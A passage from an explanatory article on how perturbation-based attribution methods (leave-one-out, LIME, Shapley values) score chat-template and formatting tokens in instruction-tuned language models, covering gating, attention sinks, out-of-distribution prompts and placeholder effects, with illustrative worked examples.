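# Reliability of perturbation-based feature attribution for instruction-tuned language models

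## Chat prompts and how perturbation methods score their parts

Perturbation-based feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. The methods aim to identify which parts of the input "were most important for the model's output" (Bau Lab course notes, *Week 7*). An analyst removes or replaces one part of the input, runs the model again and uses the change in the output to measure that part's importance. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it works on any system that accepts altered inputs. Researchers first used these methods on classifiers and later applied them to large language models, which continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

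Instruction-tuned models, which most people know as chat models, are language models that developers have trained further to answer a user's message. Software wraps every message in structural markers before the model receives it. An attribution method can give these markers large scores, sometimes larger than the score of any word in the message. Some analysts score every token and accept the result, some keep the markers fixed and score only the text, some score whole words or sentences, and some object to blanking tokens out at all.

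### The prompt behind a one-line message

A language model receives a chat as one sequence of tokens and continues it. A chat template is the fixed pattern that converts the messages into this sequence, putting markers around each message and naming its role, usually system (the developer's instructions), user or assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces one widespread pattern to OpenAI's Chat Markup Language (ChatML), an early attempt at a common standard.

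If a user types "Name the capital of France" and there is no system message, the model receives fifteen tokens under the template in Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation, counting each word and each blank line as one token.

| Position | Token | Comes from | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start-of-text token | template | marks the beginning of the prompt |
| 2 | marker that opens a role header | template | announces a role name |
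| 3 | the word "user" | template | names the role |
| 4 | marker that closes the role header | template | ends the role name |
| 5 | blank line | template | separates header and message |
| 6–10 | Name, the, capital, of, France | user | the message |
| 11 | end-of-turn token | template | closes the user's message |
| 12–15 | a second role header, with the word "assistant", and a blank line | template | the assistant header: cues a reply |

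Five of the fifteen tokens are content tokens, which come from text that a user or developer wrote. The other ten are formatting tokens, which the template adds. Six of those ten are special tokens, vocabulary entries reserved for structure, while the two role names and two blank lines are ordinary text used for structure. A system message would change these proportions. Meta's example prompt includes one that gives the model's knowledge cutoff, the current date and a statement that the model is a helpful assistant. This text counts as content if the developer wrote it, even though the user never sees it.

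Templates differ between models, sometimes even within one family. The ChatML-style template in Lambert's book would turn the same message into fourteen tokens, nine of them formatting, because it opens each turn with a single marker and then the role name, with no closing marker after the name. For Llama 4, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists the same kinds of markers under new names. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One labels each speaker with a role marker. The other encloses the user's message in a pair of instruction markers and puts nothing before the reply, so it has no assistant header to score.

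The model depends on its chat template, whatever the pattern. Lambert explains that developers leave the prompt tokens out of the training loss in instruction tuning, so the model learns to produce replies to a templated prompt but not to predict the prompt itself. Every training example still uses the template. Hugging Face warns that the wrong control tokens make performance "drastically worse", and that without the assistant header a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. This is presumably why a Llama 3 prompt, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, always ends with the last user message and then the assistant header. A formatting token can therefore have a large effect on the output even though it carries no information about capitals or France.

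### What the score measures

Attribution needs a number that can go up or down, and a chat model produces text. The usual solution is to let the model answer the complete prompt once, keep that reply exactly as it came out, and then measure how probable the same reply is under each altered prompt. Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ parts of the prompt, $S$ for the parts that remain in a given run, $x_S$ for the prompt with only those parts present, and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the original reply. The scored quantity is then

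$$v(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x_S,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each term is the log-probability of one reply token, given the altered prompt and the earlier reply tokens. By the chain rule of probability, these terms sum to the log-probability of the whole reply. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes this sum as the target in Captum, an open-source attribution library, whenever the analyst specifies a reply. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, also compute their scores by feeding the original reply tokens back into the model, without sampling new ones.

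Keeping the reply fixed saves a great deal of computation. The model can process an altered prompt and the old reply together in one forward pass, a single run through the network that gives the log-probability of every reply token. The alternative is to let the model write a new reply for each altered prompt and then compare texts, which *RoPE-LIME* (2026) describes as computationally demanding and awkward because the space of possible replies is unbounded. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) reports that an explanation from 512 altered inputs took about 15 seconds when Gemma4-8B, a general-purpose model from Google, only had to score a single answer token, and between 4 and 41 minutes when it had to write out a structured answer or a chain of reasoning each time.

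However, using a fixed reply makes the scores sensitive to wording. If the altered prompt would lead the model to answer "The capital is Paris" instead of "Paris", the probability of the original wording falls even though the substance of the answer is the same, and the method records the fall as importance. Using a fixed reply also requires log-probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, work under this restriction. They train a second model on prompts and replies from the first, and compute the scores from that second model.

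Log-probability spreads out differences between small probabilities and compresses those near one, so a part that only makes a confident model slightly less confident will look unimportant. Delaunay gives the example of a medical note with two warning signs, either of which would justify the model's decision. Removing one of them lowers the model's probability only from 0.989 to 0.943 and its log-probability by only about 0.05, although the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement) drop from 4.5 to 2.8.

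The notation $x_S$ also leaves open what replaces the missing part. This placeholder, often called a baseline in the literature, can be nothing at all, a padding token, an underscore, a mask string or some other text. Delaunay compares deletion with a mask string. Deletion leaves the neighbouring words side by side in ordinary text but moves every later token forward, while a mask string keeps the positions but inserts a symbol that was absent from the pre-training data of models of this type. The padding token is meant to bring texts in a batch to the same length, and Meta's documentation lists no other use for it. Miglani and colleagues recommend a replacement of the same kind, such as one city for another, so that the sentence stays natural.

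Shilpika and colleagues avoid choosing a single stand-in. Their score is the log of the ratio between the reply's probability under the full prompt and its probability when the value of one token is unknown:

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{p'_\mu} P(r \mid p')\, P(p'_\mu \mid p_{<\mu}, p_{>\mu})}.$$

Here $r$ is the reply, $p$ is the original prompt, and $p'$ is the same prompt with the candidate $p'_\mu$ in position $\mu$. The denominator includes every vocabulary entry, weighted by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. Computing it exactly requires one evaluation per vocabulary entry at every position, which helps explain why most work uses a placeholder instead.

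### Leave-one-out, LIME and the Shapley value

An analyst must also decide which units can be left out of the prompt. These units are called players, a term from game theory. Everything else stays in the prompt in every run and receives no score. Miglani and colleagues use the example of a sentence about a man named Dave who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, and works as a lawyer. The players are his name, city, state, occupation and pronoun, and the words between them stay fixed. When the model continued the sentence with his hobbies, the city received the highest score for golfing (1.08) and the occupation came second (0.76). That prompt had no chat template. In a chat prompt, the analyst must also decide whether the template's markers are players, and three standard methods handle them quite differently when they are.

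Leave-one-out, also known as occlusion or ablation, is the simplest. The analyst computes $v$ for the complete prompt, removes part $i$, computes $v$ again and takes the difference:

$$\phi_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

The method then restores the part and removes the next one. Because all other parts are present each time, a word in a chat prompt is always scored with the template intact. Scoring parts one at a time handles combinations poorly. If either of two phrases would suffice for the answer, as with the two warning signs in Delaunay's example, removing one changes little and both score near zero. The opposite case, where the answer needs two parts together, matters more for chat prompts. Removing either part destroys the answer, so each gets credit for the full drop.

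LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes many parts at once. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw a number of random on/off patterns $z$, where $z_i = 1$ means that part $i$ is present and $z_i = 0$ that a placeholder stands in for it.
2. Compute $v$ for each of the resulting prompts.
3. Fit a linear function to the results, giving more weight to prompts that resemble the original, and read its coefficients as the scores.

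In the version that Delaunay uses, the coefficients minimise

$$\sum_{k} \pi(z^{(k)}) \Bigl( v(z^{(k)}) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i^{(k)} \Bigr)^2 + \alpha \sum_i \phi_i^2,$$

where $\pi$ is the weight for similarity and the last term keeps the coefficients small. Delaunay bases that weight on the cosine distance between the pattern and the complete prompt, and for on/off patterns this distance depends only on how many parts are present. A prompt that lacks the word "the" therefore counts as exactly as close to the original as one that lacks the end-of-turn token, which for a chat model seems plainly wrong.

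LIME scores each part of a prompt while the rest varies randomly from run to run. If each token in the fifteen-token prompt is kept with probability one half, all ten formatting tokens remain together in about one run out of 1,024, so the linear function's weight for "France" is based almost entirely on prompts with a damaged template. More generally, Bau Lab cites 2024 research reporting that transformers, the networks behind current language models, cannot represent additive functions. A linear fit can still serve as a summary, but it is not guaranteed to be a close one.

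The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payout among the players who produced it. Start from an empty prompt, add the parts back one at a time in some order, and note how much $v$ changes when part $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \bigl( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr).$$

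The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$. The scores always add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the complete and the empty prompt. Two interchangeable phrases split the credit, as do two parts that only work together, which fixes both of leave-one-out's failures. The method does this by using incomplete prompts of every size. Each size of $S$, from zero to $n-1$, carries the same total weight, so in the fifteen-token prompt the comparison that leave-one-out makes gets only one fifteenth of the weight in a word's score. All ten formatting tokens come before a given word in only one of every eleven orders, so in the other ten the method adds the word to a prompt that is missing part of its template.

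The number of model runs also separates the methods.

| Method | Present while a part is scored | Runs for $n$ parts | Runs for the fifteen-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | all other parts | $n + 1$ | 16 |
| LIME | a random subset | a sample of the analyst's choosing | for example, 512 |
| Shapley value, exact | every possible subset in turn | $2^n$ | 32,768 |
| Shapley value, from $m$ random orders | whatever came earlier in each order | $m(n-1) + 2$ | 1,402 for 100 orders |

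Miglani and colleagues use the last of these, which gives an unbiased estimate. Another common approximation, Kernel SHAP, recovers Shapley values from a LIME-style regression with special weights. Delaunay runs it on every subset or on 512 of them, whichever is fewer, so it covers all subsets for up to nine parts. With fifteen parts, 512 subsets are under two per cent of the total. Real prompts run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and at that length even leave-one-out is slow, because its computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens. *RoPE-LIME* claims a sampling scheme whose computation grows only with the logarithm of the number of parts.

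Some of the later evidence comes from gradient methods such as saliency maps and integrated gradients. These methods differentiate the scored quantity with respect to the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model, without removing anything from the prompt. They require access to the model's weights, and they measure how sensitive the quantity is to small changes in those vectors, either at the original prompt or along a path from a baseline to that prompt.

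### A five-word example

The message about France can illustrate a complete leave-one-out calculation, with invented log-probabilities. Suppose the model answers "Paris." in two tokens, the word and the full stop. The players are the five words of the user's message and the end-of-turn token that closes it. Leaving a player out means deleting it without a replacement, and the other nine formatting tokens stay in place. The calculation takes seven runs, one with the full prompt and one with each of the six players deleted.

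| Removed part | log P("Paris") | log P(".") | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | |
| Name | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.4 |
| the | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| capital | −1.5 | −0.1 | −1.6 | 1.3 |
| of | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| France | −3.6 | −0.1 | −3.7 | 3.4 |
| end-of-turn token | −3.9 | −0.9 | −4.8 | 4.5 |

The score for "France" is −0.3 − (−3.7) = 3.4, so the reply is about thirty times as probable with the word as without it. The score for "the" is slightly negative because the reply is a little more probable without it. Most of the ranking looks sensible. "France" scores higher than "capital", and the small grammatical words have little effect. But the end-of-turn token has the highest score, 4.5, which corresponds to a factor of about ninety.

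The numbers in this example are invented, so they don't show how often this happens. Shilpika and colleagues found a similar but milder effect in real models, with structural labels that were part of the typed prompt. They tested seven prompts on eight models, none larger than about 1.7 billion parameters. In a prompt whose two halves were labeled "Sentence" and "Question", the labels themselves received high scores in most of the models shown. Scores were lower when a model's vocabulary split a label into fragments.

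The end-of-turn token's top score of 4.5 is a sound measurement, because deleting the token sharply reduced the probability of the reply. It is less clear whether the score explains why the model answered "Paris". The same token would also close the message "Name the capital of Italy", where it could easily receive the same 4.5 for the answer "Rome". Because the token is present whatever the user asks, it cannot account for the difference between the two answers, while "France" and "Italy" can. The token is still one of the causes of the reply, in the sense that a model that never registers the end of the question may never answer it.

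## How formatting tokens come to receive misleading credit

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines a set of tokens as influential if removing them would substantially affect what the model generates. The end-of-turn token in the France example clearly influences the reply in this sense, but its credit can still be spurious. Credit is spurious when it reflects a real effect that does little to favour the given answer over its alternatives, but a reader takes that effect as a reason for the answer.

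A little arithmetic separates the two effects. Let $A$ be the set of answers that the reader has in mind as alternatives, here the names of capital cities, and treat each name as a single token. Then

$$\log P(\text{Paris}) = \log P(A) + \log P(\text{Paris} \mid A).$$

The term $\log P(A)$ measures how likely the model is to name any capital, and $\log P(\text{Paris} \mid A)$ measures how likely it is to pick Paris if it names one. Removing part of the prompt can lower either term, and the leave-one-out score is the sum of the two drops. The table splits the scores from the France example into these two drops, again using invented numbers and counting only the word "Paris".

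| Removed part | Drop in log P(any capital) | Drop in log P(Paris, given a capital) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.15 | 3.25 | 3.4 |
| end-of-turn token | 3.70 | 0.00 | 3.7 |

The two scores are similar, but almost all of the score for "France" comes from the choice among capitals, while none of the end-of-turn token's score does. If the analyst instead scores the difference between log P(Paris) and log P(Rome), $\log P(A)$ cancels and the end-of-turn token's score falls to zero, provided that deleting the token leaves the relative odds of the capitals unchanged. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, credits Yin and Neubig (2022) with showing that such "a rather than b" explanations differ from ordinary ones and are easier to interpret. Nguyen also describes a closely related mistake, the self-attribution fallacy, in which a reader concludes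 from high scores on the model's own earlier reply tokens that the prompt did not matter.

Whether credit for a formatting token is misleading depends on the behavior being explained as well as the token. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) excludes Llama's structural markers from its scores because they don't reflect semantic content from the question. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but a token without semantic content can still change the model's choice. If a system message and a user message conflict, the role names may well determine which one the model follows, and it would then be correct to credit them.

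Four mechanisms can produce large spurious scores. They overlap in practice, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Gating: the reply needs the template

Suppose a model gives a sensible reply only if four formatting tokens are all present. When they are, word a adds 3 to the scored quantity and word b adds 1. If any of the four is missing, neither word has any effect. If $v$ is the scored quantity minus its value under a broken template, then $v = 4$ for the complete prompt and $v = 0$ for every prompt missing a formatting token.

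Leave-one-out gives each formatting token a score of 4, because deleting any one of them reduces the output score to zero. It gives 3 to word a and 1 to word b.

To compute the Shapley value, we can treat the total as two separate bonuses. The bonus of 3 requires all four formatting tokens and word a. When several parts are all necessary for a bonus, the Shapley value splits it equally among them, so each of these five gets 3/5 = 0.6. The bonus of 1 requires all four formatting tokens and word b, so each of those five gets 1/5 = 0.2. Each formatting token receives a share of both bonuses, for a total of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

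LIME gives the same proportions if it uses all 64 on/off patterns, weights them equally and has no penalty on the coefficients. A part's coefficient is then the average of $v$ when the part is present minus the average when it is absent.

| Method | Each formatting token | Word a | Word b | Sum over all six parts | Formatting tokens' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 80% |
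| Shapley value | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4 | 80% |
| LIME | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 1.25 | 80% |

The 80% depends on the number of necessary formatting tokens, not on what the words mean. With $k$ such tokens, their share is $k/(k+1)$ under all three methods. A template with one necessary token would receive half of the credit, and the ten formatting tokens of the France prompt would receive 91% if the reply needed all of them. A developer who adds necessary tokens to a template therefore raises its share without changing how the model answers the question.

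The methods differ more in how much they distort the words' own scores. Leave-one-out ranks the formatting tokens highest but still gives word a its full 3, because it removes the word only from a working prompt. The Shapley value divides a fixed total of 4, so any credit given to the formatting tokens reduces the words' share, and word a drops from 3 to 0.6. Word a still scores three times as high as word b, at least when the computation is exact. With sampling, LIME may lose even that ratio, because only one pattern in sixteen has all four formatting tokens and the other fifteen contain no information about either word. With ten necessary tokens, 512 random patterns would include an average of 0.5 usable prompts.

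An analyst can detect a gate by removing formatting tokens in pairs. Deleting two of the four lowers $v$ by 4, the same as deleting one, while deleting both words lowers it by the sum of their separate scores. Leave-one-out scores that add up to far more than $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ also suggest a gate, although they only show that some parts depend on each other. Here the scores add up to 20, while the difference is 4. Replacing "France" with "Italy" is another useful test, since a gate should score about the same for the new answer.

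No study appears to have run these checks on a chat model's template, so the link from gating to attribution scores is an inference. The inference seems fairly safe because chat models depend so much on their templates. Real gates are probably less strict than this one, though. A model that has lost one marker out of ten may still answer, and the marker's score would then be small.

### Attention sinks and the start-of-text token

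The start-of-text token can receive high scores for a different reason, which is how transformers work. In each layer, several attention heads update every token's internal vector. Each head computes a weighted average over that token and all earlier ones, and the model adds the result to the token's vector. The softmax function makes the weights, called the head's attention, positive and forces them to sum to one.

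A head therefore has to put its attention somewhere, even if no earlier token is relevant. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports a widely discussed explanation in which the surplus attention collects on a few uninformative tokens, called attention sinks. These are usually the first token and sometimes strong delimiters. The survey treats the mismatch between how much attention a token receives and how little it contributes as the essential property of a sink, so high attention alone doesn't qualify a token.

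Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks are useful because they limit over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the tokens' vectors more and more alike. When a head attends to a token that contributes a vector close to zero, it changes almost nothing, so the head is effectively switched off. One head they examined in Gemma 7B attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start-of-text token, whose contribution is the smallest. Larger models seem to do this more. In Llama 3.1 8B, 46% of heads gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average, compared with 78% of heads in the 405B model.

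In these models a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The start-of-text token has no earlier tokens, so its internal vectors are identical in every prompt and it cannot hold any information about France. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence that such a token can still matter to the model. Massive activations are a handful of values in a model's internal vectors that are more than 1,000 times the median. Earlier research had found them mainly on first tokens, delimiters and words with little meaning. When Owen and colleagues set these values to zero in Llama 3.2 3B, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.26 to more than 18,000. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. When they instead set the values to their averages from other texts,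 perplexity stayed at 7.26, so the model needs these values but can use the same ones for any text. Removing a token that carries them could therefore disrupt the output and earn the token credit, even if it holds no information about the prompt.

*BOS Summary* (2026) tests the same idea by giving the start-of-text token information specific to the prompt. It does this by changing the attention mask, which determines which tokens can attend to which. In all five combinations of model and input type, the start-of-text token then received less attention, and the attention it lost went to the prompt tokens.

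Formatting tokens that come after the message are a different case, because they can attend to it. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studies an image generator that wraps its text prompt in a chat template. The template tokens received 76% of the image's attention to the text, as one would expect of attention sinks, but the paper's causal analysis found that they also store meaning from the prompt. If an assistant header in a chat model does the same, some of its credit may be legitimate.

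#### What happens when the start-of-text token is missing

Barbero and colleagues trained small models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens each to find out whether the start-of-text token itself matters or only the first position. They trained some models without a start-of-text token and others with one always in first position, then tested the models with and without the token in front of the text. Sink strength in the table is the share of heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average.

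| Training | Test input | Sink strength | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| no start-of-text token | boundary token, then text | 65.10% | 2.69 |
| no start-of-text token | text only | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| token always first | token, then text | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| token always first | text only | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| token always first, other attention limited to the current document | token, then text | 90.56% | 2.67 |
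| token always first, other attention limited to the current document | text only | 0.00% | 7.78 |

How much removing the token hurts performance depends heavily on training. Models trained without it formed an attention sink on whichever token came first and performed equally well with or without it. Models always trained with it lost their sink completely when the token was removed, and their loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, which makes the average next token about 130 times less probable.

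Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, moved the start-of-text token instead of deleting it. They swapped it with the token in position 16 in 100 Wikipedia sequences of 64 tokens. They used the same 30% threshold.

| Model | Position 1, original order | Position 1, after the swap | Position 16, original order | Position 16, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
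| Llama 2 7B | 93.2% | 91.8% | 0.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98.8% | 88.6% | 0.0% | 43.1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 98.3% | 16.8% | 0.0% | 63.8% |

After the swap, both tokens acted as attention sinks in every model. The start-of-text token attracted attention in the middle of the text, and the ordinary token that replaced it attracted attention at the beginning, though only weakly in Mistral.

Kiya and colleagues attribute the first position's pull on attention to its token being able to attend only to itself, so that its vector is never mixed with others. When they forced the token in position 16 to attend only to itself, in sequences with no start-of-text token, it became a stronger sink in all five models they tried. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation. Without the start-of-text token, Llama 3.1 8B has weaker sinks in its first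 two layers, but from the third layer on the sink is as strong as before (95.35% of heads against 95.39%). In Mistral, removing the token reduces the sink from 87% of heads to 2%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's training, in which each token could attend only to a limited window of recent text, so the start-of-text token regularly fell outside that window.

#### From sinks to scores

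If we treat the text in these experiments as the fixed reply and the start-of-text token as the whole prompt, the increase in loss when that token is missing is its leave-one-out score, averaged over the tokens of the text. The table shows this increase for several released models, with the perplexities from Owen and colleagues converted to losses.

| Source | Model | Loss with the token | Loss without it | Score per token of text |
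|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen and colleagues | Gemma 7B | 1.86 | 19.56 | 17.70 |
| Owen and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 1.85 | 4.81 | 2.96 |
| Owen and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | 1.70 | 2.66 | 0.96 |
| Owen and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 1.98 | 1.99 | 0.003 |
| Owen and colleagues | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.002 |
| Peng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.66 | 2.79 | 0.13 |
| Peng and colleagues | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 2.44 | 2.39 | −0.05 |

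At this rate, the start-of-text token in Gemma 2 9B would score about 59 for a twenty-token reply, more than any word plausibly could. In the Llama and Mistral models, its score is close to zero. The Llama figures may differ because Peng and colleagues used sequences of at most 64 tokens, while Owen and colleagues used sequences of 4,096.

How much attention a token receives is therefore a poor guide to its perturbation score. The start-of-text token is an attention sink for nearly all of Mistral's heads, but removing it slightly improves the model's predictions on short texts. A bright first column in an attention map of Llama or Mistral is thus not good evidence that the first token will have a high leave-one-out score.

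Sinks most directly affect methods that treat attention weights as importance. They also seem to affect gradient methods. Nguyen found that chat-template tokens received 36% of the attribution in one gradient-based study, much of it on the start-of-text token. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring how sinks affect attribution scores in a prompt with a chat template. The table's figures for perturbation methods come from plain text without a chat template, so we can only infer that they extend to chat prompts.

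Under leave-one-out, a missing sink affects only the score of the start-of-text token. LIME and the Shapley value remove that token in about half of their runs, and they use those runs to score the other parts too. In Gemma 7B, about half of the runs would then come from a model that can barely predict text. Llama would keep working, but the sink would move to whichever token now came first, which could be a word of the question. There is also some evidence that words have larger effects when the sink is missing. When Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a sentence, such as "greatest" to "best", the other tokens' vectors in Gemma 7B changed much more without the start-of-text token than with it. Nobody seems to have checked how much this inflates the words' scores.

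The simplest way to find out whether a model has this problem is to compute its loss on several unrelated, ordinary texts, with and without the start-of-text token. If removing the token changes the loss by a large amount that is about the same for each text, the token will score highly on any prompt.

### Prompts unlike those in training

A perturbed prompt is often out-of-distribution (unlike anything the model saw in training). Miglani and colleagues give an example from their sentence about Dave in Palm Coast. Perturbing only the token "Palm" produces the name of a city that doesn't exist in Florida, and the model's output may change for that reason alone.

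Removing formatting tokens can cause a more drastic change. If a run removes the end-of-turn token and the whole assistant header from the France prompt, the text ends with "Name the capital of France". As Hugging Face warns, the model may then continue the message, perhaps with "and its population", instead of answering it. The analyst still scores the original reply, "Paris.", which now has a very low probability. The score reflects the switch from answering to continuing, and the model may still be able to name the capital as well as before.

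In the gating example, words have no effect without the template, so runs with a broken template only dilute their scores. A model that continues text still responds to the words, but in a different way. When the Shapley calculation adds "France" to a prompt without an assistant header, it measures how much the word raises the probability that the text continues with "Paris." This effect may differ in size or even sign from the effect in a working chat prompt, yet the method averages the two. In the France prompt, ten out of eleven orders add a given word while the template is incomplete, so most of the average could come from the wrong task. LIME has the same problem for the same reason. Leave-one-out is the least affected, because only the scores of the formatting tokens reflect a change of task.

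*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) evaluates attributions by removing and restoring parts of the prompt, in tasks where the model must answer with a single word such as "Positive" or "Negative". For Llama, the prompts always end with the assistant header, because otherwise the model might not answer in the required format and the evaluation could go wrong. This precaution suggests that the problem is real. Mistral did not need it, presumably because its template has no assistant header.

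This is only indirect evidence, since the paper doesn't report how often Llama departed from the format or what it wrote when it did. The training experiment by Barbero and colleagues shows more cleanly that unfamiliar structure can ruin a model's predictions, because removing the start-of-text token hurt only the models that had always been trained with it. But that experiment measured loss on plain text and involved no switch of task. The claim that broken templates make chat models continue the text, and that this drives the scores of formatting tokens, is therefore still an inference.

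An analyst can easily test whether a perturbation has changed the task by letting the model write freely from a sample of the perturbed prompts and reading the results. If many of them continue the question or open a new user turn, the scores mix two tasks. For short answers, a check that takes less work is to add up the probability of all reasonable answers, the $P(A)$ from the beginning of this section. If that sum falls sharply but the odds between Paris and Rome stay about the same, the perturbation has changed the task but not the model's preference among the answers.

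### Placeholders and shifted positions

The three mechanisms so far concern the removed token's function. Removing a token also has side effects, which depend on what takes its place.

The model processes a placeholder like any other token, even though the placeholder is meant to represent absence. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that take both images and text, replaces selected question tokens with the padding token and blurs selected image regions. It leaves the chat-template tokens unchanged. A padding token in the middle of a question looks more out of place than a blurred region in a photograph. An end-of-sequence token would be an even worse replacement if the model treats it as the end of the text.

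Some evidence suggests that stray structural tokens harm a model's predictions. Peng and colleagues put up to eight copies of the start-of-text token in front of a text and measured the loss on the rest. With eight copies instead of one, the loss rose from 3.22 to 3.92 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 2.44 to 2.91 in Mistral 7B. Repeating the first ordinary token of the text instead did less damage, raising the loss from 3.32 to 3.66 in Llama and from 2.39 to 2.44 in Mistral. In the experiment by Kiya and colleagues, a start-of-text token in position 16 drew attention from between 43% and 76% of heads. Owen and colleagues note that GPT-2 uses the same vocabulary entry to mark the start and the end of a text. An analyst who uses that entry as a placeholder for a word may create a new attention sink in the middle of the question.

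The error can go in either direction. If a structural placeholder replaces the word "the" and makes the reply less probable, the drop is wrongly attributed to "the". If the same placeholder replaces the end-of-turn token, it may serve as a boundary marker itself, making the end-of-turn token look less important than it is. Leave-one-out inserts only one placeholder at a time, whereas LIME and the Shapley value replace half of the prompt on average, or seven or eight of the fifteen tokens in the France prompt, so their errors should be larger.

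Deletion avoids the placeholder but shifts the rest of the prompt. For example, deleting seven tokens at the beginning moves every later token by seven places. How much this matters probably depends on how the model represents position. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) studies an older model that adds a learned vector for each absolute position. Giving the first token the vector for position 2 left it with only 3% of the attention it had received from later tokens, while blanking out its content left 99.7%. Most recent open models instead use rotary position embedding, which encodes position by rotating the vectors that determine attention. Kiya and colleagues gave the first token a random rotary position in five such models. The sink stayed about as strong in four and became stronger in Mistral.

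These results suggest that recent models may tolerate shifted positions fairly well, at least with respect to the sink. They provide little evidence about whether a shift changes the probability of a reply. Deletion can also move a token into first position, where it becomes the sink, and this happens with either way of encoding position. LIME and the Shapley value shift token positions in nearly every run. Leave-one-out shifts the later tokens by one place, or by a few if the deleted unit is longer.

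Nobody appears to have measured how much of a formatting token's score comes from the placeholder or from the shift in positions, so both links are inferences from what happens to loss and attention. An analyst can estimate the placeholder's effect by inserting it into the complete prompt without removing anything. Most software for open models also lets the analyst set position numbers by hand, so they can test the shift by deleting a token and leaving a gap in the numbering. If the score changes when they close the gap, the difference comes from the renumbering.

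## The case for scoring every token, formatting included

A chat model processes the end-of-turn token in the same way as the word "France". Both become vectors and pass through the same layers, and later tokens can attend to either. An analyst who scores only the user's words assumes, before running the model, that the reasons for the reply lie in those words, and will miss any that lie in the template.

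Hiding the text a template adds can hide the cause of a reply. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) prints the templates of LLaDA and Dream, two language models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA's template adds only markers and role names to the user's message. Dream's also inserts a system message, "You are a helpful assistant.", which the user never typed. That sentence is harmless, but a template could also insert an instruction to answer in French. An analyst who hid everything the template adds would then search the user's message for a cause that is only in the template.

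Instruction tuning adjusts the model to predict replies, and it can change anything that helps with this, including what the model stores in the vectors at the role markers. Many people nevertheless believe the markers can't matter in this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, describes them as structural delimiters that developers do not train to carry semantic meaning. This may be true of the developers' intentions, but it's weak evidence about the result of training.

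Scoring every token is mostly a habit, and hardly anyone seems to defend it as a principle. An analyst passes the whole prompt to an attribution method and reports all the scores. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) scores every token in the text of the prompt. The experiment asked GPT-5.2 each causal-reasoning question 100 times, then another 100 times for each token it removed, so a 60-token question would take 6,100 runs. Removing certain tokens made accuracy collapse completely, and tokens that look inconsequential also affected it. An analyst who had scored only the important-looking words would have missed those. This supports the habit of scoring everything, but the experiment tested only the wording of the questions, so it shows nothing about chat markers.

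### What the boundary between turns does

Research on tokenization provides better evidence about templates. A tokenizer normally splits text in one fixed way, but the same vocabulary allows other splits, such as "c", "a", "t" for "cat". In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave chat models text split into single characters, which the models had never seen in training. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 90.8% of its usual performance across 20 benchmarks, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 79.4%. Models without instruction tuning produced garbled text full of odd spellings.

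To find the source of the robustness, Zheng and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.2 1B on instruction data, changing one thing each time. They then gave each version instructions split into characters and computed a spelling score, the share of words in its output that are among the 10,000 most common English words.

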